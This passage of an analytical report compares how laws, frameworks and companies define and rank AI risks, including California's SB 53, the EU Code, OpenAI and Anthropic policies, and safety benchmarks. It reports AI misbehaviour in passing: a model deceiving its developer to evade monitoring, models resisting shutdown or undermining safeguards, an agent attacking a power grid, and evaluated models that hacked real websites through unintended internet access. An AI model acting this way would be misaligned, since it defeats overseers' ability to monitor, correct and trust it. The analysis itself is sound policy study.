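The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This measures marginal risk against a baseline of textbooks and search engines. A company can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model already gives them, which guards against risk creep. The EU's Code, by contrast, uses other models as the baseline for theft. A company doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. That makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but the baseline will move each time someone releases a more capable open model.

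The definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks companies have to write about. SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These rules don't set a level of catastrophic risk at which a company must hold a model back.

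Some duties begin well below 50 deaths. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any death or injury from loss of control of a model. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

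The figure of 50 came late in the drafting. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and more than 50 in a later analysis. The financial threshold stayed at $1 billion. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the law doesn't require the same review for the definition of catastrophic risk.

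New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as harm to at least 100 people or about $1 billion in damage, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it, then signed a heavily amended one in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the pathways and exclusions, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

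States with identical definitions may still make different decisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that New York is giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. That office could interpret "material" or "single incident" differently from officials in California.

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

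### Grades in China and Britain

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance, not law, issued by a standards committee and a computer emergency center, both under the country's internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, lists five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. A model that plans deliveries for one shop would presumably get a lower grade than the same model directing traffic in a large city.

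Unlike California's thresholds, which describe the damage, these factors describe the system and its use. A regulator can observe a system's use and scale before anything goes wrong, but can only estimate how many victims a hypothetical disaster would have. The disadvantage of grading systems by these factors is that two with the same grade could have very different worst cases.

China's non-binding framework covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, consider it an open question how the Communist Party ranks them. The framework's new edition has more on weapons and loss of control than the first, including a suggestion of "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But the main motive for China's binding AI rules has so far been a wish to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary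 concerns. A ranking by legal duties would therefore put political content first.

Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework to NIST's, which also leaves organizations to rank their own risks, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Ten days after publishing the framework, the standards committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

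The UK's National Risk Register, which also isn't a law, helps officials and emergency services prepare for disasters, from floods to terrorist attacks. For each risk, the government describes a reasonable worst-case scenario and places it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. It assesses likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards.

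The grid is better than the risk matrix with equal steps that Cox criticized, because each boundary on the register's likelihood scale is five times the one before: 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The boundaries for deaths rise in the same way, from 8 to 40, 200 and 1,000. Moving up one level in likelihood and down one in deaths therefore leaves the expected number of deaths roughly unchanged:

5 × 1/5 = 1

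Two risks in neighboring squares can still be in the wrong order, and the top level of impact has no upper limit. To appear on the grid, a risk also needs a scenario that could happen within a few years. The 2023 edition treated AI in general as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and left it off the grid.

### One attack on six scales

Suppose an AI agent, built on a frontier model and running without human oversight, shuts down a power grid in winter. The blackout kills 300 people, and burst pipes and ruined equipment cost $6 billion. This would count as a catastrophe under some definitions but not others.

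| Source | Term | People | Money | Would the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number | No number | Almost certainly, as cyber offence |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Extremely serious risk | Not a grading factor | Not a grading factor | Depends on the system's use, intelligence and scale |
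| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic impact | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | No, one level below |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | No, one level below |

The attack exceeds both of California's limits six times over, but it would need more than three thousand times as many deaths to count as catastrophic in the expert survey. A headline that AI has a 20% chance of causing a "catastrophe" could be using either threshold. A blackout too small to meet OpenAI's definition doesn't remove cyberattacks from the company's list, because the company considers the worst that could plausibly happen, and a larger attack could meet the definition.

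The scales also balance money against lives very differently. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of people gives a rough exchange rate, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion:

- California and New York: $1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million
- UK register: £10 billion ÷ 1,000 = £10 million
- OpenAI: $200 billion ÷ 2,000 = $100 million
- Saeri and colleagues: $100 billion ÷ 1 million = $100,000

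Nobody proposed these figures as values for a human life, and three of the four are probably accidental results of choosing round numbers. But they affect which risks reach the top. If a death is valued at $10 million, as in the kitchen example, deadly events qualify more easily than expensive ones under OpenAI's definition, while expensive events qualify more easily on the survey's scale.

The same attack could also fall outside California's definition if a criminal had used the model as an assistant and supervised every step. The 300 deaths and the $6 billion would be the same, but California's pathway for cyberattacks requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight. The attack would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. The pathway for weapons has no such condition, so it covers expert-level help to a human terrorist. The EU's Code covers help to human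 hackers as well, since it includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

This gap matters because criminals can do a lot of damage with AI that remains under their control. Lawmakers may have wanted to leave ordinary hacking to existing criminal law, but that law punishes hackers and doesn't require AI developers to plan for the risk.

### Counting one incident at a time

Now suppose the agent attacks ten smaller grids over several months, and each blackout kills 30 people and causes $600 million in damage. The totals are unchanged:

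- Deaths: 10 × 30 = 300
- Damage: 10 × $600 million = $6 billion

Each of the ten attacks is below both of California's limits, so they are catastrophic only if counted together as one campaign. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident", so a regulator or a court would have to decide how to count them, and a developer would have a strong interest in having them counted separately.

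The rule has the same effect on fraud. An unsupervised model that tricked 2 million people out of $1,000 each would have stolen $2 billion, which is twice the limit, and theft by false pretense is one of the listed acts. But the victims might have no connection to one another and the thefts could take a year, so they might not count. It would be strange to count the theft of $2 billion from one bank but not from 2 million households.

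The single-incident rule most clearly excludes harms that build up without a crisis, such as gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. Either could occur without any single incident injuring 50 people, and most of the steps leading to it would be legal.

There is a good case for the rule all the same. Without it, the threshold would partly measure how popular a product is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each has a one in 10 million chance per year of dying because of bad advice from it:

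1 billion × 1/10,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

That is twice California's limit, although the risk to each user is tiny and the chatbot may save many more lives with good advice. A rival chatbot with 10 million users and advice ten times as dangerous would cause only 10 deaths a year and stay below the limit. A rule that covers only single incidents avoids this odd result.

Victims and regulators can also respond to repeated harms, such as blackouts or fraud, as they accumulate, so the law has more reason to require preparation for a one-time disaster. A threshold based on a single incident is easier to administer, because a developer can report an attack within 15 days of discovering it, but nobody could identify the day a population became too dependent on AI. It also avoids the expert survey's apparent confusion between single events and running totals.

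A legislature could keep the single-incident rule and cover accumulating harms with a second threshold, based on a year's total and adjusted for the number of users. That total would be hard to measure because someone would have to estimate how many deaths a model contributed to and how many of those people would have died anyway.

The EU's Code has no single-incident rule. It treats a model's reach as a reason to consider a risk systemic, and its examples include risks to public mental health, which would probably build up across millions of conversations. But it sets no numerical threshold at which a company must act. This leaves signatories room to argue about whether a slow harm is systemic, much as California's single-incident rule leaves developers room to argue about whether ten blackouts are one incident.

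## Comparing lists that disagree

Two regulators can agree on all the deaths and financial losses from ten blackouts and still put the blackouts in different classes, because one counts them as a single attack and the other counts them separately. Many differences between risk lists are like this. Before deciding which of two lists is right, it helps to find out what, if anything, their publishers disagree about.

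### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose the cook in the household with the frying pan puts burns first on a list of kitchen dangers, and the landlord puts fire first. There are four possible explanations:

- *Facts.* The landlord thinks a fire is more likely than the cook does. Records from similar kitchens could show who is right.
- *Values.* They agree about the chances, but the cook cares more about frequent pain and the landlord about a remote chance of death. More records won't help.
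- *Scope.* The landlord's list covers only damage to the building, so burned hands were never eligible.
- *Who should act.* The landlord agrees that burns are a serious problem but thinks preventing them is the cook's job.

Several of these can apply at once, and publishers don't usually explain which. A reader can often separate them in four steps:

1. Match the entries by meaning, not by name. "Misinformation" on OWASP's list is mostly about a model's own mistakes, while "manipulation" in the EU's Code is about distorting what people believe or do.
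2. Check whether each list could have admitted the other's top entry. If its rules exclude that kind of entry, the difference is at least partly one of scope.
3. Put both risks on the same scale of severity, over the same period. Some of the gap between the expert panel and the forecasters would probably disappear here.
4. Imagine that each publisher accepts the other's probabilities and damage estimates. If the lists would then match, the disagreement is about facts. If they still wouldn't, it is about values or about who should act.

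### Eight risks on six lists

In the table below, "top" means a list's highest class. That class is the first three places for OWASP, the Tracked Categories for OpenAI, and the four thresholds for Anthropic. It is the four named risks for the EU's Code, the pathways in the definition of catastrophic risk for California, and the risks with the five highest mean severity scores for the expert survey. "Included" means the risk appears in some lesser way.

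| Risk | OWASP, language models | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Absent | Top | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Top | Absent | Top | Top | Top |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Top | Top | Top | Included |
| Manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Top | Absent | Included |
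| False information | Included | Absent | Absent | Included | Absent | Top |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included | Absent | Included |
| Job loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Included | Included | Absent | Top |

Biological weapons top five lists, more than any other risk. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because four of the five lists are about catastrophes from the most capable models, and AI companies borrow from one another. For example, OpenAI took its five tests partly from Meta and notes that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

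Several risks are missing from a list because they fall outside its scope. OWASP covers attacks on AI applications but not attacks that people carry out with AI. Anthropic studies job loss but handles it outside its policy. The EU would also look quite different if the comparison had a column for the AI Act's tiers, which impose heavy duties on hiring software partly because it can discriminate.

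Some of the marks were close calls. OWASP's "excessive agency" is about permissions, which are only part of losing control. OpenAI is marked "included" because its Research Categories cover models that resist shutdown or undermine their safeguards. One could argue for "top", since the company also tracks self-improvement partly because it could affect human control. A signatory to the EU's Code could assess job loss as a risk to society as a whole, although it isn't one of the four named risks.

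Neither discrimination nor job loss is at the top of any of the six lists. Yet more documents in the AI Risk Repository mention unfair discrimination than any other subdomain.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI started tracking persuasion in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" on a scale that ran from low to critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. That month OpenAI removed the persuasion category and the grades "low" and "medium".

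There is little evidence that OpenAI dropped a test its models were about to fail. OpenAI says the two lower grades had played no practical part in its work. However, the next grade up was "high", the level at which the framework now requires safeguards.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying and continued to investigate influence operations. It also supported an industry standard and state legislation in Florida and California on showing where AI-made content comes from. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

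A few months later, the EU's Code named harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, so OpenAI needed a policy on it again. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It describes three capability tiers for each of those and none for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four. The document is a public summary, so a fuller version may contain the missing tiers.

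OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is new. The label is a little strange, since the company had graded its models on persuasion for more than a year. One defense is that the old grades measured how persuasive a model was, while the Code concerns how far a model could distort the beliefs or behavior of whole populations.

The need for society-wide solutions is the less convincing of OpenAI's two original reasons for excluding persuasion. Under the framework, OpenAI should contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, and to better cyberdefense policies if one reaches High in cybersecurity. Those risks also need help from outside the company, yet OpenAI tracks them. It must therefore have excluded persuasion because of the definition of severe harm.

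That definition counts deaths, grave injuries and money. Suppose 4 million voters discuss an election with a chatbot that quietly favors one candidate, and one in 200 switches sides:

4,000,000 ÷ 200 = 20,000 voters

If the chatbot switched 20,000 votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 40,000, enough to overturn a lead of 30,000 without killing anyone or destroying any property. This might not be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would easily fit under the Code, which covers risks to society as a whole.

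Testing a model can't settle whether a stolen election is as bad as a disaster that kills thousands, because that is a question of values. Counting political harm also doesn't guarantee it a high rank. The expert survey included it, but the survey's designers put election interference on the second-lowest of five levels.

OpenAI's better argument, in its newer document, is that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing before release. A propagandist and an honest campaigner may ask for the same paragraph, so testing the model's answers can't distinguish them. Someone monitoring the service, however, might notice 500 accounts requesting slight variations on one post.

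But monitoring can catch a campaign only after it has started, and only on the company's own service. It is also less useful if the model itself is manipulating people in millions of private conversations that each look harmless. A better check in that case would be to measure before release how much the model shifts people's opinions compared with a human campaigner. The result would matter to both sides. If models were no more persuasive than leaflets, the EU would have much less reason to keep manipulation among its four named risks.

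Other companies treat harmful manipulation differently. Google DeepMind tracks it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, although Anthropic's September threat intelligence report covers influence operations the company disrupted.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, but cyberattacks were not among Anthropic's four threat models in February 2026. Anthropic's own documents differ from one another almost as much as the two companies do.

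OpenAI worries that a model able to break into all kinds of software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It also worries that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring might leave the company unable to track any of the other risks.

In February, Anthropic explained that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons because access to materials is the bigger obstacle to developing them, while knowledge does more to speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons. Its reasons for leaving out cyberattacks are harder to find. The closest it comes to one is that it gives priority to chemical and biological weapons partly because people can't build robust defenses against them as they can against cyberattacks. It also considers chemical weapons less worrying than biological ones because attackers would probably need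 many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which gives defenders chances to notice. Many cyberattacks would also have to be repeated to cause a catastrophe, giving defenders similar chances.

Later versions of the policy didn't add cyberattacks, but other documents from the company include them:

| Anthropic document | Date | Purpose | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Meeting California's law | Included |
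| Responsible Scaling Policy, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Voluntary safety policy | No threshold |
| Risk reports | February and August 2026 | Assessing the company's main threats | No threat model |
| Advanced AI Framework | June 2026 | Advice to governments | One of four risks |
| Threat intelligence report | September 2026 | Describing misuse the company disrupted | One of seven areas |

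Anthropic explains in its account of the compliance framework that its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The company has assessed at least one newer model, Mythos 5.1, under both the policy and the framework, according to the model's system card. A missing threshold in the policy therefore doesn't mean that nobody at Anthropic checks for the risk.

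The advice to governments is harder to reconcile with the policy. Anthropic (2026) recommends legal duties for four risks, including offensive cyber operations, whose potential harm is "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems". The company's 2025 proposal for federal law mentioned weapons and misaligned models but not cyberattacks, so its view of what governments should regulate seems to have changed. It now wants the law to require developers to publish a report assessing all four risks at least every six months. Anthropic's own risk report, published two months after this recommendation, had no threat model for cyberattacks and would have fallen short of the proposed requirement unless another document assessed that risk.

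The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called the omission of cyberattacks odd "even now". Mowshowitz understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

If that argument is right, the difference is largely one of scope. OpenAI would count a cyberattack that cost $300 billion as severe harm, but Anthropic might not consider it a catastrophe, even if the two companies agreed about its likelihood and cost.

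There is also the factual question of whether defenders can repair flaws about as fast as models find them. If they can, Anthropic's comparison with biological weapons is a good one. If they can't, Anthropic's case for leaving cyberattacks out gets weaker with each new model.

Anthropic's policy also covers part of the cyber risk under sabotage, where its threat model includes AI systems that plant and exploit security flaws. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents could be evidence about cybersecurity on a list like OpenAI's, but they fit more naturally under misalignment on Anthropic's. Anthropic's list most clearly lacks a threshold for people who use its models to attack someone else.

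### Races and concentrated power

Competitive dynamics and power centralization are both in the expert survey's top five by mean severity, but no company framework in this comparison has a separate entry for either. The companies build their lists around what a model can do, and neither risk is an ability of a model. Suppose two countries use identical models, but a single company controls all access in the first and twenty companies compete in the second. The models would get the same score on every evaluation, but the first country would have a much bigger problem with concentrated power. Competitive dynamics could be worse in the second, because adding competitors can give each of them more reason to rush even as it spreads power out.

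Anthropic's threat model for automated research comes closest to covering power. It describes an authoritarian government that gets ahead in AI, uses the lead to get further ahead, and ends up with overwhelming advantages in war and surveillance. Anthropic is most concerned here about lasting changes in the global balance of power, and thinks the stakes "could be a multiple" of those in its other threat models. Its staff had not agreed on how likely the scenario was.

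A structural risk may be the largest danger in Anthropic's report, by the company's own account. But the company measures it indirectly, by asking whether a model can do the work of Anthropic's researchers. This is reasonable because the scenario depends on automated research, but it can't detect power that concentrates for more ordinary reasons, such as one company buying most of the world's computer chips.

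One provision of the policy deals with power more directly. For models that reach the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even their own insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from using AI to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. Its own plans include keeping logs of its AI development and checking them for worrying behavior by insiders.

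Anthropic's concern about power is weaker in its proposal for law than in the threat model the proposal is based on. In its June advice to governments, Anthropic defines the risk from automated research as the possibility that such research could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks: biological weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. A government that seized a permanent advantage without any of these might fall outside the definition.

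A safeguard against one risk can also increase another. By August, Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capability, it was only about a month ahead. Keeping Model 2 private makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but also gives Anthropic a research tool that nobody else has. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought this could help Anthropic reach artificial general intelligence first. The decision would be an improvement under a list of misuse risks, but might not be under one that included concentration of power.

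The companies' frameworks give competition as a reason for their rules but don't list it as a risk. Anthropic cites competition to explain why it won't make its strongest promises alone, and OpenAI has rules for relaxing its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Both companies therefore treat competition as an external pressure, though they are also two of the leading competitors.

The experts and the companies disagree mostly about who should act. A company can't escape a race by running evaluations, and competition authorities and legislators have tools that it lacks. The leading AI companies also have a conflict of interest because they are among the most likely to hold any concentrated power, so it would be unwise to rely on their lists for a warning about it, however sincere they are. Companies could still supply facts that regulators need, such as how far their internal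 models are ahead of the ones they sell.

### Present harms and rare catastrophes

The longest-running dispute over AI risk is between people who would first address harms already happening, such as discrimination, and people who would start with rare catastrophes. Company frameworks mostly put catastrophes first. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

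The best argument for starting with catastrophes is that they are huge and allow no second chance. People harmed by an unfair hiring program can complain, and courts and journalists can make the company fix it, but nobody can learn to handle a pandemic by trial and error. Anthropic considers even a modest increase in the risk of a chemical or biological attack a high priority, and for comparison it cites an estimate that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths.

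People who would start with present harms can argue that those harms are certain, that they have identifiable victims, and that investigators can check whether a remedy worked, which nobody can do for spending to prevent a hypothetical pandemic. They can also argue that delay is unfair, because discrimination often falls on people who were already at a disadvantage, and telling them to wait because more people might die one day asks them to keep suffering harm for the sake of everyone else's safety.

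Expected damage shows how much of this depends on numbers. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 4,000 people a year, at a cost of $50,000 each, and an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people, with each death valued at $10 million as in the kitchen example:

- Hiring program: 4,000 × $50,000 = $200 million a year
- Pandemic: 10 million × $10 million = $100 trillion

The two are equal if AI adds a yearly chance of a pandemic of:

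$200 million ÷ $100 trillion = 1 in 500,000

Many people who worry about AI and biology would put the chance well above that, so the pandemic seems to be by far the larger risk. But this result depends on using one hiring program to represent all discrimination by AI, which it does poorly. With a thousand such programs, the break-even point rises to 1 in 500 a year, and it is much less clear which risk is larger. The comparison also counts a lost job only as lost money, the kind of simplification that people who focus on present harms object to.

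Some of the questions that divide the two sides have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet, and others are moral:

| Question | Kind | Favors catastrophes first if | Favors present harms first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe in the next ten years? | Factual | The chance is well above the break-even point | The chance is far below it |
| Would smaller accidents give enough warning? | Factual | The first serious case could be the disaster | People would have time to react |
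| Does work on one also reduce the other? | Factual | Catastrophes need methods of their own | Audits and liability for today's systems would also restrain dangerous ones |
| Do people who may never be born count? | Moral | They count fully | Duties to living people come first |
| Can many small losses outweigh a few deaths? | Moral | No, or only in huge numbers | Yes |
| Is a harm worse when it falls on people who already face unfair treatment? | Moral | Only the total matters | Yes, apart from the total |

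People can put catastrophes first without caring about future generations, since a pandemic would kill people alive now, and they can put present harms first while accepting that catastrophes are possible. An advocate who presents either view as simply following the evidence has probably left out a moral premise.

The two sides also compete less than their dispute suggests. A biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge couldn't easily swap jobs with a civil rights lawyer who audits loan decisions. The two sides do compete for legislators' time, public attention and some research money, and rankings matter there.

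Developers of the most capable models have a strong case for giving catastrophes special treatment, because few other people can test those models before release or guard them against theft. The case is much weaker for governments as a whole. They already have courts, regulators and laws against discrimination, and employers can use AI to break those laws today. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, with duties for hiring software and separate duties for models that might help someone make a weapon.

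## Finding out what a ranking changes in engineering and regulation

People argue over which AI risks should rank highest because they expect a high rank to bring more money, testing and legislation. But a risk can also rank high because it already gets a lot of attention. Suppose a household writes "fire" at the top of its list of dangers and buys an extinguisher the same week. The list may have led to the purchase, or the family may have planned the purchase first and written the list to match. A fire next door could also have prompted both, in which case the family would have bought the extinguisher without the list.

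Timing rules out some of these explanations, since a ranking can't cause attention that came before it. A rule written in advance is better evidence if it names a step and the company takes that step when the rule applies. The best evidence would come from comparing two similar risks with different ranks, because a frightening incident would probably draw attention to both, while a ranking would draw more to the higher-ranked one.

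### How OpenAI's threshold affected Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

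The breach of Hugging Face complicates the story. Astra had no part in it, but it happened shortly before the announcement and also led OpenAI to pause work. The company's later accounts make it possible to separate most of the steps by cause:

| Step | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both |
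| Pause in Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | The Critical threshold |
| Monitoring of all other work in which Astra uses tools | The Critical threshold |
| Hold on the largest planned training run, until August 28 | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | The Critical threshold |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical, and required monitoring when the model used tools in training and tests. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all tool use. The threshold probably explains the difference, although OpenAI might have monitored a more capable model more closely anyway.

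These steps had drawbacks, so they were more than a change of wording. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also accepted that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws.

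On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. It acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release but gave no earlier release date, so the length of the delay is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

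OpenAI tests for some risks outside its Tracked Categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, also covers prompt injection, self-harm and the safety of users under 18. But the framework sets no threshold for any of these that would require OpenAI to pause work.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, four months before the Astra announcement, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Neither the company's voluntary policy nor its February risk report covered that kind of attack, so it took a costly step against a risk missing from its main list of priorities.

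The restriction shows that a company can act on a risk without first ranking it highly in its voluntary policy. However, Anthropic's compliance framework for California did cover cyberattacks, and that legal list may have played some part in the decision.

Anthropic's later documents suggest that a risk can also get attention before it is ranked. In June, two months after the restriction, the company added cyberattacks to the risks it wants governments to regulate, but didn't add them to its own policy. The timing fits the idea that a rank reflects attention a risk already has, though the models' growing abilities could easily explain both the restriction and the advice to governments.

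Even if both companies acted, OpenAI's threshold made a difference, because outsiders knew in advance what the company had promised to do at the Critical level and could check whether it did. Anthropic's policy didn't specify how good at hacking a model had to be before the company would restrict it, or what would justify lifting the restriction. OpenAI's threshold may also have made it act sooner, since "cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof. Two cases are too few to test this. A better test would be how the same company handles a model that falls just short of a threshold, because similar staff would face a similar danger without the rule.

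### What public benchmarks test

A ranking could also affect engineering by changing what people test. Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that let developers compare scores. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They looked at which benchmarks five leading developers used, chose five that seemed relevant to the Code and added a newer one. The six contained 194,955 questions in total.

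The Code lists abilities a model might have, such as evading human oversight, and tendencies it might show, such as bias. Experts labeled 597 of the questions with the abilities and tendencies each one tested, and a question could have several labels. The researchers then compared three AI models with the experts and used the one that agreed with the experts most to label the whole set.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to make things up, and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. Counting all the questions together gives a different balance, because the benchmarks vary so much in size:

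- Hallucination: 104,640 ÷ 194,955 ≈ 54%
- Discriminatory bias: 56,249 ÷ 194,955 ≈ 29%

Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, concerned loss of control. None tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Of the 844, 813 were about "misalignment" and mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Even 0.4% overstates the coverage, since a model could answer every question correctly and still resist being shut down.

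The Code doesn't specify which abilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so the researchers decided this themselves and counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. With that grouping, the benchmarks' coverage of harmful manipulation is 88.2%, but only 642 questions, about 0.3%, directly tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. As with the misinformation entries in the AI Risk Repository, one decision about grouping moves a risk from nearly ignored to dominant.

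The study also can't show whether the Code changed anything, because all six benchmarks existed before the Code did and so provide only a starting point. It leaves out tests that bear directly on catastrophes, such as SecureBio, a biology benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Counting questions is also a poor measure of effort. One trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help may cost more than 100,000 multiple-choice questions and reveal more about weapons.

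Newer studies cover more benchmarks and find different gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how well agent benchmarks cover ten risks. Coverage is high for tool misuse and for risks from interactions between agents, but very low for reliability, which was one of the best-covered subjects in the older benchmarks. Coverage is only moderate for prompt injection through material that an agent reads, even though OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list. If OWASP's ranking drove benchmark design, we would expect that coverage to be higher.

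*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Just two were designed to be able to uncover completely unforeseen risks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, so most benchmarks can't show whether a model's failures are trivial or disastrous.

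This matters because engineers may treat the worst score as the top priority. Yu and colleagues suggest also considering how often people ask about each topic:

share of all requests answered unsafely = share of requests on the topic × share the model doesn't refuse

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, using a collection of real conversations. The model refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so violence had the worse score. But sexual requests were far more common:

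- Sexual content: 5.93% × 15.2% ≈ 0.90%
- Violence and extremism: 0.79% × 19.4% ≈ 0.15%

By this measure, sexual content is about six times as large a problem as violence. (The paper's table puts violence ahead, but the table's results for these two topics don't match the paper's formula.) Neither ranking accounts for severity, and one useful answer to a person planning an attack could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

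### What governments and researchers write about

In regulation, researchers have measured attention by counting documents. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI with activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They used the same 24 risks as the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, so the two are easy to compare. The second column of numbers below shows how many documents set out specific measures in some detail.

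| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | In experts' top five by severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | No |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | Yes |
| False information | 91 | 25 | Yes |
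| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | No |
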